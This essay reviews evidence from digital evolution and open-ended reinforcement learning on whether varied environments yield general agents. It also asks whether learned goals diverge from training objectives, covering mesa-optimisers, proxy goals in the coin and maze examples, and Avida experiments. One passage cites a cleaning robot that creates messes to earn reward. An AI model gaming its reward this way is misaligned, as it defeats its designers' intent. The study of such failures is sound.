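# Do Varied Environments Produce General Agents? Evidence from Digital Evolution and Open-Ended Learning

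## The question, the two ways of training, and the terms

In digital evolution, researchers let populations of computer programs copy themselves with errors and compete, and then study what selection produces. In open-ended learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers keep changing the tasks or surroundings of an artificial agent (a program that observes a situation and acts in it) as the agent improves, hoping that it will acquire abilities that carry over to situations it has never encountered. Both fields are modeled on biological evolution, in which copying, variation and selection in a changing world have kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years.

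Natural selection favours only reproductive success, yet it produced humans, who do mathematics, use contraception and value many things besides offspring. A simple criterion may also produce complex systems in machine learning, where engineers optimise a system for a single number and then have to work with whatever that process produces. Nobody can rerun human evolution to see which factors mattered, but experimenters can rerun a simulation with one thing changed.

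### The argument from human evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the argument in a form that later work on machine learning has borrowed. They distinguish what a thing has been optimised to do from what the thing itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching itself. Some trained systems may be like the cap. Others may search among possible plans, comparing them against an internal criterion. No programmer writes that criterion, and training only selects for behaviour that scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because it sits one level below the training process that found it.

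Their example is evolution. To a first approximation, it selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism's genes reach later generations, counting the copies that relatives carry. Plants rely on heuristics that selection has already fixed. Humans also plan, which lets them do things that selection did not shape, such as building computers. Planning also lets them do badly by the standard of genetic fitness. For example, people who decide not to have children are competently pursuing goals that do not include spreading their genes.

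Hubinger and colleagues argue that selection left humans with ends different from its own because the human ends take less computation to pursue. Food, resources, community and mating are easy to pursue directly, and in the ancestral environment pursuing them correlated well with survival and reproduction. A person who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that eating and cooperating serve that end. A child of such a species would learn not to stub its toe only by realising that an injury slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also had no sensory evidence that DNA existed, so a desire to spread it, unlike a liking for food, would have required an inborn model of it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) repeats the comparison, with pleasure, love and curiosity as the human objectives.

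In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Others, including *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, dispute its premises, while *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* defends the claim that people regularly trade genetic fitness against other values.

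The argument runs together four claims, and any of them could fail while the others stand:

1. Varied environments produce general ability.
2. Simple objectives produce unexpected behaviour.
3. The goal that an agent learns can differ from the objective of its training.
4. Computer experiments resemble evolution closely enough to count as evidence about what such a process tends to produce.

The second claim is easy to confuse with the third. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) describes a cleaning robot that earns a point for every mess it cleans and therefore makes new messes. Its behaviour surprises its designers but fits the objective exactly, and the fault lies in what they chose to count. Contraception is different because it lowers the quantity that selection favoured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between goal misspecification, where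 the given goal is a poor stand-in for the intended one, and goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns the wrong lesson from its training.

The first and third claims, by contrast, may be connected. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that varied environments favour systems that search for a good action in each case, because fixed heuristics would have to work in every case. They also expect complex environments to offer more proxies, which are easier targets that usually correlate with the objective. If both conjectures are right, the conditions that make an agent capable may also make its goal harder to predict.

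### Two loops

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly selects, copies and mutates candidate solutions. Suppose an experimenter wants a simulated robot to walk and starts with four controllers, each a list of random numbers that turns sensor readings into leg movements. In one-minute trials, the robot travels 1, 4, 0 and 6 metres with the four controllers. The experimenter deletes the two worst, copies the two best, makes small random changes to the numbers in the copies, and runs the trials again. Most changes shorten the distance or have no effect. Occasionally a change adds half a metre, and the experimenter copies that controller in the next round. The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Algorithms* describes this procedure as a search through policies. A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation.

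Digital organisms, the self-copying programs of digital evolution, can evolve without the experimenter scoring them. Suppose one program copies itself every 100 processor steps and a mutant needs only 90. If each starts as a single copy, with no deaths and room to grow, there will be 2⁹ = 512 copies of the original and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the mutant after 900 steps. Once memory fills up, the faster copier tends to crowd out the slower.

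Reinforcement learning runs on a different loop: the agent acts, receives a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy. One common version, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s, and after every step updates it:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ makes later reward count for slightly less. For example, suppose a corridor has three squares, with food worth 1 in the last, where the trial ends. If α is 0.5, γ is 0.99 and all estimates start at zero, the agent's first step from the second square onto the food raises the estimate for that step to 0.5. On the next trip, the step from the first square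 to the second earns no reward, but it leads to a square where the best estimate is 0.5, so its own estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.25. The estimates thus rise for earlier steps as well as the last one, and the agent learns to head for the food from the start.

The walking robot got one score for a whole trial. The agent in the corridor learned from every step, within its own lifetime.

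### Genes that build learners, and policies that act

The bigger difference is that biological evolution changes genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) explains that a brain's wiring is far too complex for the genome to specify connection by connection, since a fully connected network of N neurons has about N² connection strengths. The genome instead encodes rules for wiring, and Zador calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck". An animal that eats fruit might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are. Zador argues that when conditions change within a lifetime, a mixture of inheritance and learning can work better than inheritance alone.

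Reinforcement learning usually has no such bottleneck, because the algorithm adjusts the acting policy directly. This difference bears on the third claim. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that having to specify a brain through DNA favoured compact designs and made an accurate inborn picture of genetic fitness hard to encode. If human motives owe much to that constraint, an agent without it might develop different kinds of motives or a more faithful copy of the objective. *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the related point that evolution would be a closer analogy to machine learning if it selected whole brains that already had the concepts needed to represent the possible goals.

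We cannot tell from a method's name which side of this line it falls on. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that mutates obstacle courses and keeps the novel ones, much as evolution keeps creating niches. But the system optimises the walking agent on each course directly, using an algorithm called evolution strategies, which does not require the agent to be a learner. Reinforcement learning, meanwhile, can produce behaviour that looks like learning. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), agents experimented in unfamiliar games until they recognised that they had reached a rewarding state.

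### Fitness, reward and learned goal

In evolution, fitness is the expected rate of reproduction. In an evolutionary algorithm, it is the score the program uses to choose which candidates to copy. Reward is the number that a reinforcement learning agent is trained to accumulate while it acts. Fitness and reward are both training objectives, which are quantities that selection or learning increases.

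Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed why fitness and reward need separate names. Their simulated animal gained fitness only during time steps when it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly add fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. They searched for the reward function that produced the highest average fitness, and the best one penalised thirst as well as hunger. Because the animal had a limited lifetime in which to learn, it gained more fitness with this reward than with one based on fitness alone.

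*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) points out that an engineer supplies the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas the source of an animal's reward traces back to evolution. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as slowly aligning the reward function with fitness, without any clear fixed point at which the process would stop, so the inherited reward can keep changing. Hamidi and Deacon also caution against taking the word "optimise" too literally, since standard evolutionary theory includes genetic drift and relaxed selection, and not every trait exists because it raised fitness.

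A learned goal is the outcome an agent pursues after training. Observers infer it from the agent's behaviour in situations where possible goals conflict. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" call for the same behaviour. Distinguishing the two goals requires a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the agent walks skilfully to the red objects, it has learned a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. An agent that bumps into walls has instead lost its competence. Goal drift is a change in what an agent or lineage pursues over time, within one long run or across generations.

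### Generality and open-endedness

Generality means competence over many tasks held out from training. Zero-shot performance is performance on a new task without further training. A specialist does well in one environment, while a generalist does acceptably in many. Raw scores are hard to compare across environments, because ten points may be a good score in one game and a poor one in another. Researchers therefore often measure regret, the gap between the return (the total reward) an agent obtains and the best return obtainable in the same environment.

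Open-endedness is harder to define, but a working definition is a process that keeps producing new and more complex challenges and solutions instead of settling on one answer. Wang and colleagues give an example from nature, in which trees with edible leaves pose a problem and giraffes and caterpillars are two solutions. Trees were themselves once a solution to some other problem, which makes them a stepping stone, something that matters because more complex things can build on it.

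Formal definitions of open-endedness differ over what has to continue. According to *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), an observer considers a process open-ended if, after any time t, it later produces something new to that observer. A process that generates ever-longer strings of random digits would meet this definition. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) therefore adds that the products must be learnable, so that a longer history makes the next ones easier to predict. A television that switches channels at random keeps surprising the viewer but fails this condition. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) finds no rigorous definition in earlier work and proposes asking whether ever-better performance requires a continuing supply of useful information about the environment.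 Every experiment ends, so a finished run can at most show that novelty had not stopped by then.

### Five things that "diversity" can mean

Environment diversity is how much training environments differ from one another, and the phrase means little until one adds in which respect. At least five things can vary:

- Layouts. The arrangement of walls, gaps or objects changes and the aim stays put. One concrete arrangement, such as a single maze, is a level.
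- Tasks. The agent has to achieve different things, perhaps hiding from another player in one game and moving a sphere next to a pyramid in the next.
- Rewarded functions. In some digital evolution experiments, organisms earn extra processing time for carrying out particular computations, and the experimenter varies which computations earn it. The organism receives no instructions. A lineage that happens to compute the right thing simply copies itself faster.
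- Opponents, or other players generally. The room and the rules may be identical while the best move changes with whoever else is there.
- Conditions over time. Two populations can face the same set of conditions, one in rapid alternation and the other in long stable stretches. This kind of change bears most directly on evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful new variants when conditions shift.

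Experiments often combine several of these kinds of variation. Stooke and colleagues define a task in XLand, their simulated three-dimensional environment, as a world, a game and a set of co-players, which correspond to layouts, tasks and opponents in the list above. More variation of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to fetch a coin across many generated layouts. The coin always lay at the far end, so the agent learned to go there rather than to the coin.

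### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Much of the evidence about surprising behaviour consists of case reports. A single well-documented case proves that something can happen, but case reports don't show how often it happens, because experimenters are more likely to write up surprising runs than ordinary ones. Human evolution is also a single case, one very long run without a control group.

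Controlled experiments can support claims about causes. If two groups of agents differ only in how their training tasks were chosen, a gap in their scores on held-out tasks is evidence that the choice affected performance, at least for that simulator and learning algorithm. Whether the result holds in another world is usually an open question.

Behavioural tests investigate which goal an agent has learned by placing it where two candidate goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the agent earns low reward in the new setting and its path looks more like the pursuit of some reward than the output of an arbitrary policy. Even then, more than one goal may fit the behaviour. Their coin agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level, and it took further experiments to favour the first explanation.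 Behaviour cannot distinguish between goals that always require the same actions. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always lights a lamp and is the only way to light it, so an agent that values button presses will act identically to one that values lamplight.

Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, such as how the benefit of flexible behaviour should change as environments become more varied. It can expose a hidden condition in an argument that sounds general and help experimenters choose which quantity to vary, but it cannot show that a real training process meets the assumptions. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own model of why varied environments favour search, which they call a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

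## What theory predicts about varied environments and generalists

Specialists are common even though nearly every natural environment varies, which is puzzling if varied environments produce general ability. According to *The problem of mediocre generalists*, the ecologist Richard Levins built some of the earliest models to address this puzzle. He assumed that generalists are at a disadvantage because traits that raise fitness in one environment lower it in another. In his models, the outcome depends on the shape of that trade-off, on whether conditions vary over time or across space, and on the "grain" of the environment. An environment is fine-grained if each individual experiences many conditions during its life, and coarse-grained if each experiences only one or a few.

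### Environments that change over time

Suppose wet and dry years alternate, with one generation per year. A population of wet-year specialists multiplies by 1.5 in wet years and by 0.5 in dry ones, for an average of 1.0. A population of generalists multiplies by 0.95 every year. The specialists have the higher average, but their numbers fall faster. A thousand specialists become 1,500 after a wet year and 750 after the dry year that follows, while a thousand generalists become 950 and then about 903. After 20 years, about 56 specialists and 358 generalists remain.

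The reason, as *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable* explains, is that reproduction multiplies across generations. Long-term fitness therefore depends on the geometric mean of the yearly multipliers:

G = (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T)^(1/T)

For the specialist, G is √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 0.87, against 0.95 for the generalist. When fluctuations are modest, G is roughly the ordinary mean m minus v/(2m), where v is the variance, so variability reduces growth. Both lineages shrink at these rates, but a better food supply that raised every multiplier by the same percentage would not change which one takes over.

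Biologists call the generalist's strategy bet-hedging. *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) defines a bet-hedger as a strategy with lower mean fitness than its rival that wins because its fitness varies less. This advantage depends on individuals having bad years at the same time. If their luck is independent, it averages out within each generation and the arithmetic mean matters more. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) found in simulations that strategies with more variable payoffs evolve in fine-grained environments.

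The generalist in this example does the same mediocre thing every year, and two other strategies beat it. A lineage whose offspring become wet-year or dry-year specialists at random, half of each, multiplies by exactly 1.0 every year. A lineage whose offspring each read a cue about the coming year, with 80% accuracy, multiplies by 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3, minus any growth lost to sensing. Alternating conditions alone favour low variance in growth. They favour flexible behaviour only if something in the environment predicts the change and the machinery for using it doesn't reduce growth too much.

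There is also some dispute over the geometric mean. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* considers organisms that split their offspring between a rich habitat with occasional catastrophes and a poorer, stable one. The geometric mean is highest when about 80% go to the rich habitat, but, as the title indicates, the strategy with the highest geometric mean need not be the one most likely to avoid extinction.

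The calculation doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, which usually averages reward over many levels. If the multipliers above were rewards, training on their average would favor the specialist, at 1.0, over the generalist, at 0.95. An evolutionary algorithm is closer to the biological case when it tests all candidates in one condition and switches the condition between generations.

### Environments that differ from place to place

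Now suppose a wet valley and a dry hillside lie side by side. Each has room for a fixed number of adults, and the young scatter at random over both. Each specialist multiplies by 1.5 in its own habitat and by 0.5 in the other, while the generalist again multiplies by 0.95 in both.

If dry specialists fill both places and a few wet specialists arrive, the wet specialists multiply three times as fast as the residents in the valley and a third as fast on the hillside. Their share of the population therefore grows by a factor of (3 + 1/3)/2, or about 1.67, in the first generation. Dry specialists gain in the same way when they are rare, so neither type can eliminate the other. Once each makes up half the population, the average multiplier is 1.0 in both places, and a rare generalist with a multiplier of 0.95 dies out.

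This outcome requires competition within each habitat. If all the young competed for places in one common pool, both specialists would average 1.0 and nothing would protect the rarer one. The outcome also depends on how much being a generalist reduces reproduction, since a generalist that multiplied by 1.05 in both habitats would displace both specialists. Experiments on microbes test whether real generalists have this disadvantage. Organisms that can choose where to live have even more reason to specialise, because migration lets them affect which environments they encounter, as *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* points out.

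In computer experiments, this means a population can cope with every environment without containing a single generalist. Researchers have to test individual agents across environments to find out whether any are generalists.

### Variation helps only if environments share structure

These models assume that one wet year resembles the next, so that past adaptation pays off later. The no-free-lunch theorem describes what happens without any such resemblance. David Wolpert and William Macready proved it for search algorithms, which look for inputs where an unknown function has a high value. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains, all of these algorithms perform equally well if one averages uniformly over every possible function between two finite sets. In symbols, for any two algorithms a and b,

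Σ P(y | f, m, a) = Σ P(y | f, m, b)

where the sum runs over all functions f, and y is the list of values that the algorithm finds in m evaluations. The theorem counts only inputs that the algorithm has not tried before. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that this removes any credit for going back to a point already known to be good.

Suppose three boxes each contain either a coin or nothing, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. A searcher opens the first box and finds a coin. The second and third boxes each hold a coin in two of the four arrangements still possible, so no rule for choosing the next box beats any other. Practice on a thousand earlier sets of boxes would not help. But if there are always exactly two coins, in adjacent boxes, the middle box always has one. A searcher could learn this from earlier sets and use it on a new one.

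Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that the theorem applies to a set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among its inputs always gives another function in the set. The boxes with adjacent coins fail this condition because shuffling can put the coins at the two ends. Igel and Toussaint report that only a negligible share of all possible sets meets the condition, and that practical classes of problems are unlikely to. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) makes the related point that a uniform average puts most of its weight on nearly random functions.

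So the theorem is a poor argument against general agents in a world with regularities, but it does refute the idea that variety is enough. Training on many mazes can help in a new maze only if the mazes have something in common and the learning algorithm tends to pick it up. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) uses the standard term for this tendency, inductive bias, meaning the functions an algorithm tends to learn.

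Even when tasks share structure, a learner may not benefit from more of them without information about how they are related. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) studied a learner that receives a fixed number of labelled examples from each of many tasks, all with the same best classification rule. A procedure with information about how informative each task is can improve as the number of tasks grows. But Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that when labels are noisy enough, no algorithm can guarantee such an improvement from the data alone. With little noise, simply pooling the data is nearly optimal. At any noise level, knowing which tasks are closest to the target task helps a great deal.

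*When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) extends the impossibility result to arbitrarily large samples per task. These results concern guarantees, though, and the paper notes that faster learning is very likely possible on any particular set of tasks.

### What a competent agent must have learned

Two papers from Google DeepMind instead assume that an agent already performs well under varied conditions, and derive what it must have learned.

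*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) varies the conditions and keeps the task fixed. The environment is a network of variables that each take finitely many values and depend on their direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and a known utility function scores the result. The best decision must depend on the conditions, and the decision must not affect the other variables that determine the score, which holds for classifying an image but not for most reinforcement learning. An outsider changes the conditions by intervening, for instance by forcing a variable to take some value or by choosing at random between two interventions. The agent knows which intervention has occurred and must achieve low regret under all of them without retraining.

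Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such environments, an optimal agent's policy determines the whole network of causes that lead to the utility, including variables the agent never observes. The policy of an agent with small regret determines an approximate network, which may lack weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is sufficient for finding good policies.

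The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a switch, when on, lights a lamp with probability p, which an observer wants to find. The agent bets on whether the lamp is lit and scores 1 if it is right. The observer announces that someone will force the switch on with probability q and will otherwise force the lamp off. The lamp is then lit with probability qp, so an optimal agent bets on "lit" only if qp is above one half. If its bet changes at q = 0.625, p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A similar test with the switch forced off shows whether the switch affects the lamp. Repeating this for each variable, with the others held fixed, recovers the network.

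Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead keep the environment fixed and vary the task. Their environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, its policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

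√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, this gives 0.2 at depth 11 and about 0.06 at depth 101.

The proof again relies on a forced choice. For example, suppose a sticky door opens on 80% of pushes. An agent will push it ten times, and its first action commits it to the door opening either at most r times or more than r times. When r = 7, "more than 7" is the better choice, with a probability of about 0.68. When r = 8, "at most 8" is better, at about 0.62. An observer who sees the agent switch between these values can infer that the door opens about 80% of the time. More pushes give a finer estimate, which is why competence at deeper goals requires a more accurate model.

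In both papers, an agent "contains" a model if someone could compute the model from the agent's choices. By this definition, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose two features of a state always change together. An agent that only has to reach new goals can plan with the probabilities of moving between states, without knowing which feature causes the other. It would need to know that if it also had to cope with someone interfering with one of the features.

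### Imperfect agents and unknown goals

The theorem does not cover some agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent must achieve each goal immediately after its next action, it can be optimal at all of them by knowing only which action is best, so its policy need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. Even agents with deeper goals need not learn about rare events, because the error in a small probability can be large relative to the probability itself.

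A more practical worry is that real agents may fail completely at some goals, which would make the bound on their worst performance uninformative. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. They could still recover the environment's probabilities from these agents with low average error, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, roughly as the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

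Later proofs relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only low average regret over a set of test goals. That condition is more realistic, but it weakens the conclusion because the error bound includes a term proportional to the average regret, which remains even for deeper goals. Nayebi also shows that an agent that can't see the full state must remember the differences between histories that matter for its tests. It need not represent distinctions that the tests never involve, so the choice of training tasks still matters.

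Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain how broad cognitive abilities arose in nature without appealing to particular pressures such as uncertain resources or complex social life. This seems too strong. The theorem shows what an agent must know if it solves many tasks, but it doesn't explain why selection would have favoured solving them, as theories about resources and social life are meant to do.

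The theorems also don't determine which goal an agent will have. Richens and Everitt assume a known utility function, and Richens and colleagues supply the goal as an input. An accurate model helps with almost any goal, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red objects could have the same map of a maze. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover a competent agent with the wrong goal. An agent that is asked to fetch a coin but runs to the end of the level counts as having failed, even if it knows how to reach the coin. Separate theorems deal with proxy goals and regret.

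## Evolution experiments with self-replicating programs

A population of self-copying programs in varied conditions could evolve into generalists, stay specialised and readapt by mutation whenever conditions change, or split into several coexisting kinds of specialist. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart in digital evolution because they can stop a run, read every genome and test any organism in any environment.

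### Tierra and its parasites

*Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* traces the field to Thomas Ray, an ecologist who built a system called Tierra around 1990. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and released it into a block of simulated memory with room for several hundred programs. Each program had a virtual processor, a simulated chip that carried out its instructions in order, and the processors took short turns. The system introduced random errors during copying and in programs already in memory. When memory filled up, it deleted programs, usually the oldest, to make room. Ray set no task, so a program left more descendants by copying itself in fewer steps or by avoiding deletion for longer.

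Tierran programs could run their neighbours' code but could not overwrite it. To jump to another routine, a program specified a short pattern of instructions, and its processor searched the surrounding memory for the nearest match. In Ray's runs, mutation produced programs of about 45 instructions that had lost their copying routine. Such a program could not reproduce alone, but when it was next to a full-length program, its search for the missing routine ended inside the neighbour, and it copied itself with the neighbour's code. Ray called these programs parasites, and they reproduced quickly because they were short. As they spread, selection favoured hosts that resisted them, and later some hosts captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves.

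Ray had not planned this variation. The memory and the rules stayed the same, but conditions changed because the programs were part of one another's environment. The parasites were unexpected, but they left many copies of themselves, which is what selection in Tierra favoured. They were no more general than their ancestor, since they succeeded by losing an ability. As a case report, Tierra shows that organisms can create variation in their environment without an experimenter introducing it. Measuring the effect of that variation requires a comparison with populations that have no parasites, which other researchers later made in a system called Avida.

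### Nine rewarded functions

Avida lets researchers reward particular computations with extra processing time. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how a complicated ability can evolve from simple ones. The organisms had circular genomes made of 26 types of instruction. Each population began as 3,600 copies of a handwritten ancestor with 50 instructions, of which 15 handled replication and 35 did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of being replaced by a random one, and copying sometimes added or dropped an instruction. A newborn organism replaced its parent or one of its parent's neighbours, so the population stayed the same size.

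Organisms could earn processing time by reading in 32-bit numbers and outputting the result of a logic function. One such function, EQU ("equals"), gives a 1 wherever two inputs agree and a 0 elsewhere, so for the four-bit inputs 1100 and 1010 it gives 1001. The only logic instruction available is nand, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. Nand of 1100 and 1010 is 0111. Nand of 1100 and 0111 is 1011, nand of 1010 and 0111 is 1101, and nand of those two results is 0110. This is the XOR of the original inputs, with a 1 wherever they differ. Nand of 0110 with itself flips every bit and gives 1001. EQU takes five nand operations, more than any other function of one or two inputs, and this route passes through two simpler functions, NAND and XOR.

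Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine functions. Each one multiplied an organism's processing speed by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nand operations that the function requires. NOT and NAND doubled the speed, XOR multiplied it by 16 and EQU by 32. Each function was rewarded only once per lifetime, but rewards for different functions multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine ran about 34 million (2²⁵) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

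After nearly 16,000 of the ancestor's generations, 23 of 50 populations (46%) had evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible choices. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), which was not a statistically significant difference. It evolved at least once under each choice, so no single simpler function was indispensable. When only EQU was rewarded, none of 50 populations evolved it, although they produced more genotypes on average than the first 50 (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

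In one successful population, Lenski and colleagues traced every mutation on the line of descent to the first organism that performed EQU. Of 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. The harmful mutation at step 110 destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms carried that genotype, and the next mutation produced EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, they reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU, and the organism lost the function. In 5 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of these EQU depended on it. Selection could not have favoured these mutations for what they made possible. They survived because the next mutation arose before competitors had eliminated the organisms carrying them.

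The same organism needed 35 of its 60 instructions to perform EQU, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. This is strong evidence that simpler functions were stepping stones to EQU. But the experiment varied the set of rewarded functions, and the experimenters chose all of those functions and gave larger rewards for harder ones. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" and reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. This is a good answer to doubts that selection can build complex features, but it doesn't explain where a graded series of useful functions would come from if nobody supplied one.

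The lineage in the case study eventually performed all nine functions, so it was a generalist of a kind. However, its environment rewarded all nine functions at once and never changed. No function was held out, so the experiment does not measure how an organism would cope with an unfamiliar task.

### Losing functions that no longer pay

Even when all nine functions were rewarded, organisms had trouble keeping a broad set of them. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function, but the reward for EQU was large enough to outweigh the loss.

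Organisms can also lose functions that are no longer useful. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, discusses two reasons for this in bacteria that have lived on glucose for decades. A mutation that helps in the current environment may damage an ability that matters only elsewhere. Alternatively, random mutations may degrade the unused ability because selection no longer removes them.

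Elizabeth Ostrowski, Charles Ofria and Richard Lenski used Avida in 2007 to study why generalists lose unused functions. They put generalists into an environment that rewarded only one function and tracked whether they kept the others. As the organisms improved at the rewarded function, they often lost the rest. Neutral and harmful mutations caused most of the losses. Beneficial mutations were much rarer but disproportionately likely to destroy a function. So a generalist in a narrow environment tends to become a specialist even if keeping its unused abilities does it little harm.

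### Environments that switch back and forth

If organisms lose functions they don't use, rewarding a function intermittently might preserve a wider range of functions. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, tested this with an ancestor that already performed XOR and EQU. Performing XOR always multiplied an organism's speed by 8. In a static environment, performing EQU always multiplied it by 32. In a "benign" cycle, the reward for EQU switched on and off, and in a "harsh" cycle, EQU alternately multiplied and divided speed by 32. Each treatment had 50 populations, and the cycling populations went through 200 cycles of about 30 generations each.

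The static populations kept EQU. In the benign cycle, the number of organisms performing it dipped whenever the reward stopped and recovered quickly when the reward resumed. In the harsh cycle, EQU disappeared abruptly and came back just as readily. One mutation disabled EQU and another restored it, often at a different place in the genome, so the organisms were not learning when to perform it.

This repeated loss and recovery changed the genomes. Canino-Koning and colleagues tested all 3,025 single mutants of the most common genotype in each population. Mutations were more likely to break EQU in genomes from the changing environments, and a second mutation was more likely to repair it. These genomes also contained vestigial instructions, which had once contributed to EQU but no longer did. The researchers suspect that this old code makes recovery easier, but it played only a small role in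 their regression. The number of working instructions accounted for most of the explained variation in how often EQU returned.

Canino-Koning and colleagues then rewarded dozens of new functions, each of which raised speed by 20%. If evolving in a changing environment made lineages adaptable in general, the cycling populations should have outperformed the static ones. Populations still in the harsh cycle performed significantly fewer functions than the static populations. Those from the benign treatments performed slightly more than the static populations, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the harsh cycle stopped, its populations caught up with the static ones in discovering new functions. The continuing swings had probably held them back, since a 20% bonus matters little beside a function that can multiply or divide speed by 32. The researchers conclude that benign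 cycles help populations adapt to entirely new tasks. Their data support an advantage over harsh cycles, but not over a static environment.

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, varied how fast conditions changed. Environment A doubled a program's speed for each of three functions it performed and multiplied it by 0.8 for each of three others, and environment B did the reverse. For some populations, the two environments alternated every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average. Others lived permanently in A or B, or had a random combination of rewards and penalties that changed about every 30 generations. Each regime had 20 populations, which evolved for about 30,000 generations.

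Kumawat and colleagues took the most common genotype in each population and created every variant with one or two mutations, about three million per genotype. They then counted the variants that were perfectly adapted to the opposite environment. The median was about 45,800 (1.5% of the variants) when the environment switched every 30 generations, about 4,600 when it switched every 300 generations, 16 in the random regime and 1 in constant environment A. The ancestors of the most common genotype were typically fully adapted within 3 updates of a switch in the 30-generation regime, compared with 19 in the 300-generation regime. An update is Avida's unit of time, and a generation here lasts about 10 updates. Lineages that faced a switch every 3 generations tracked their environment poorly.

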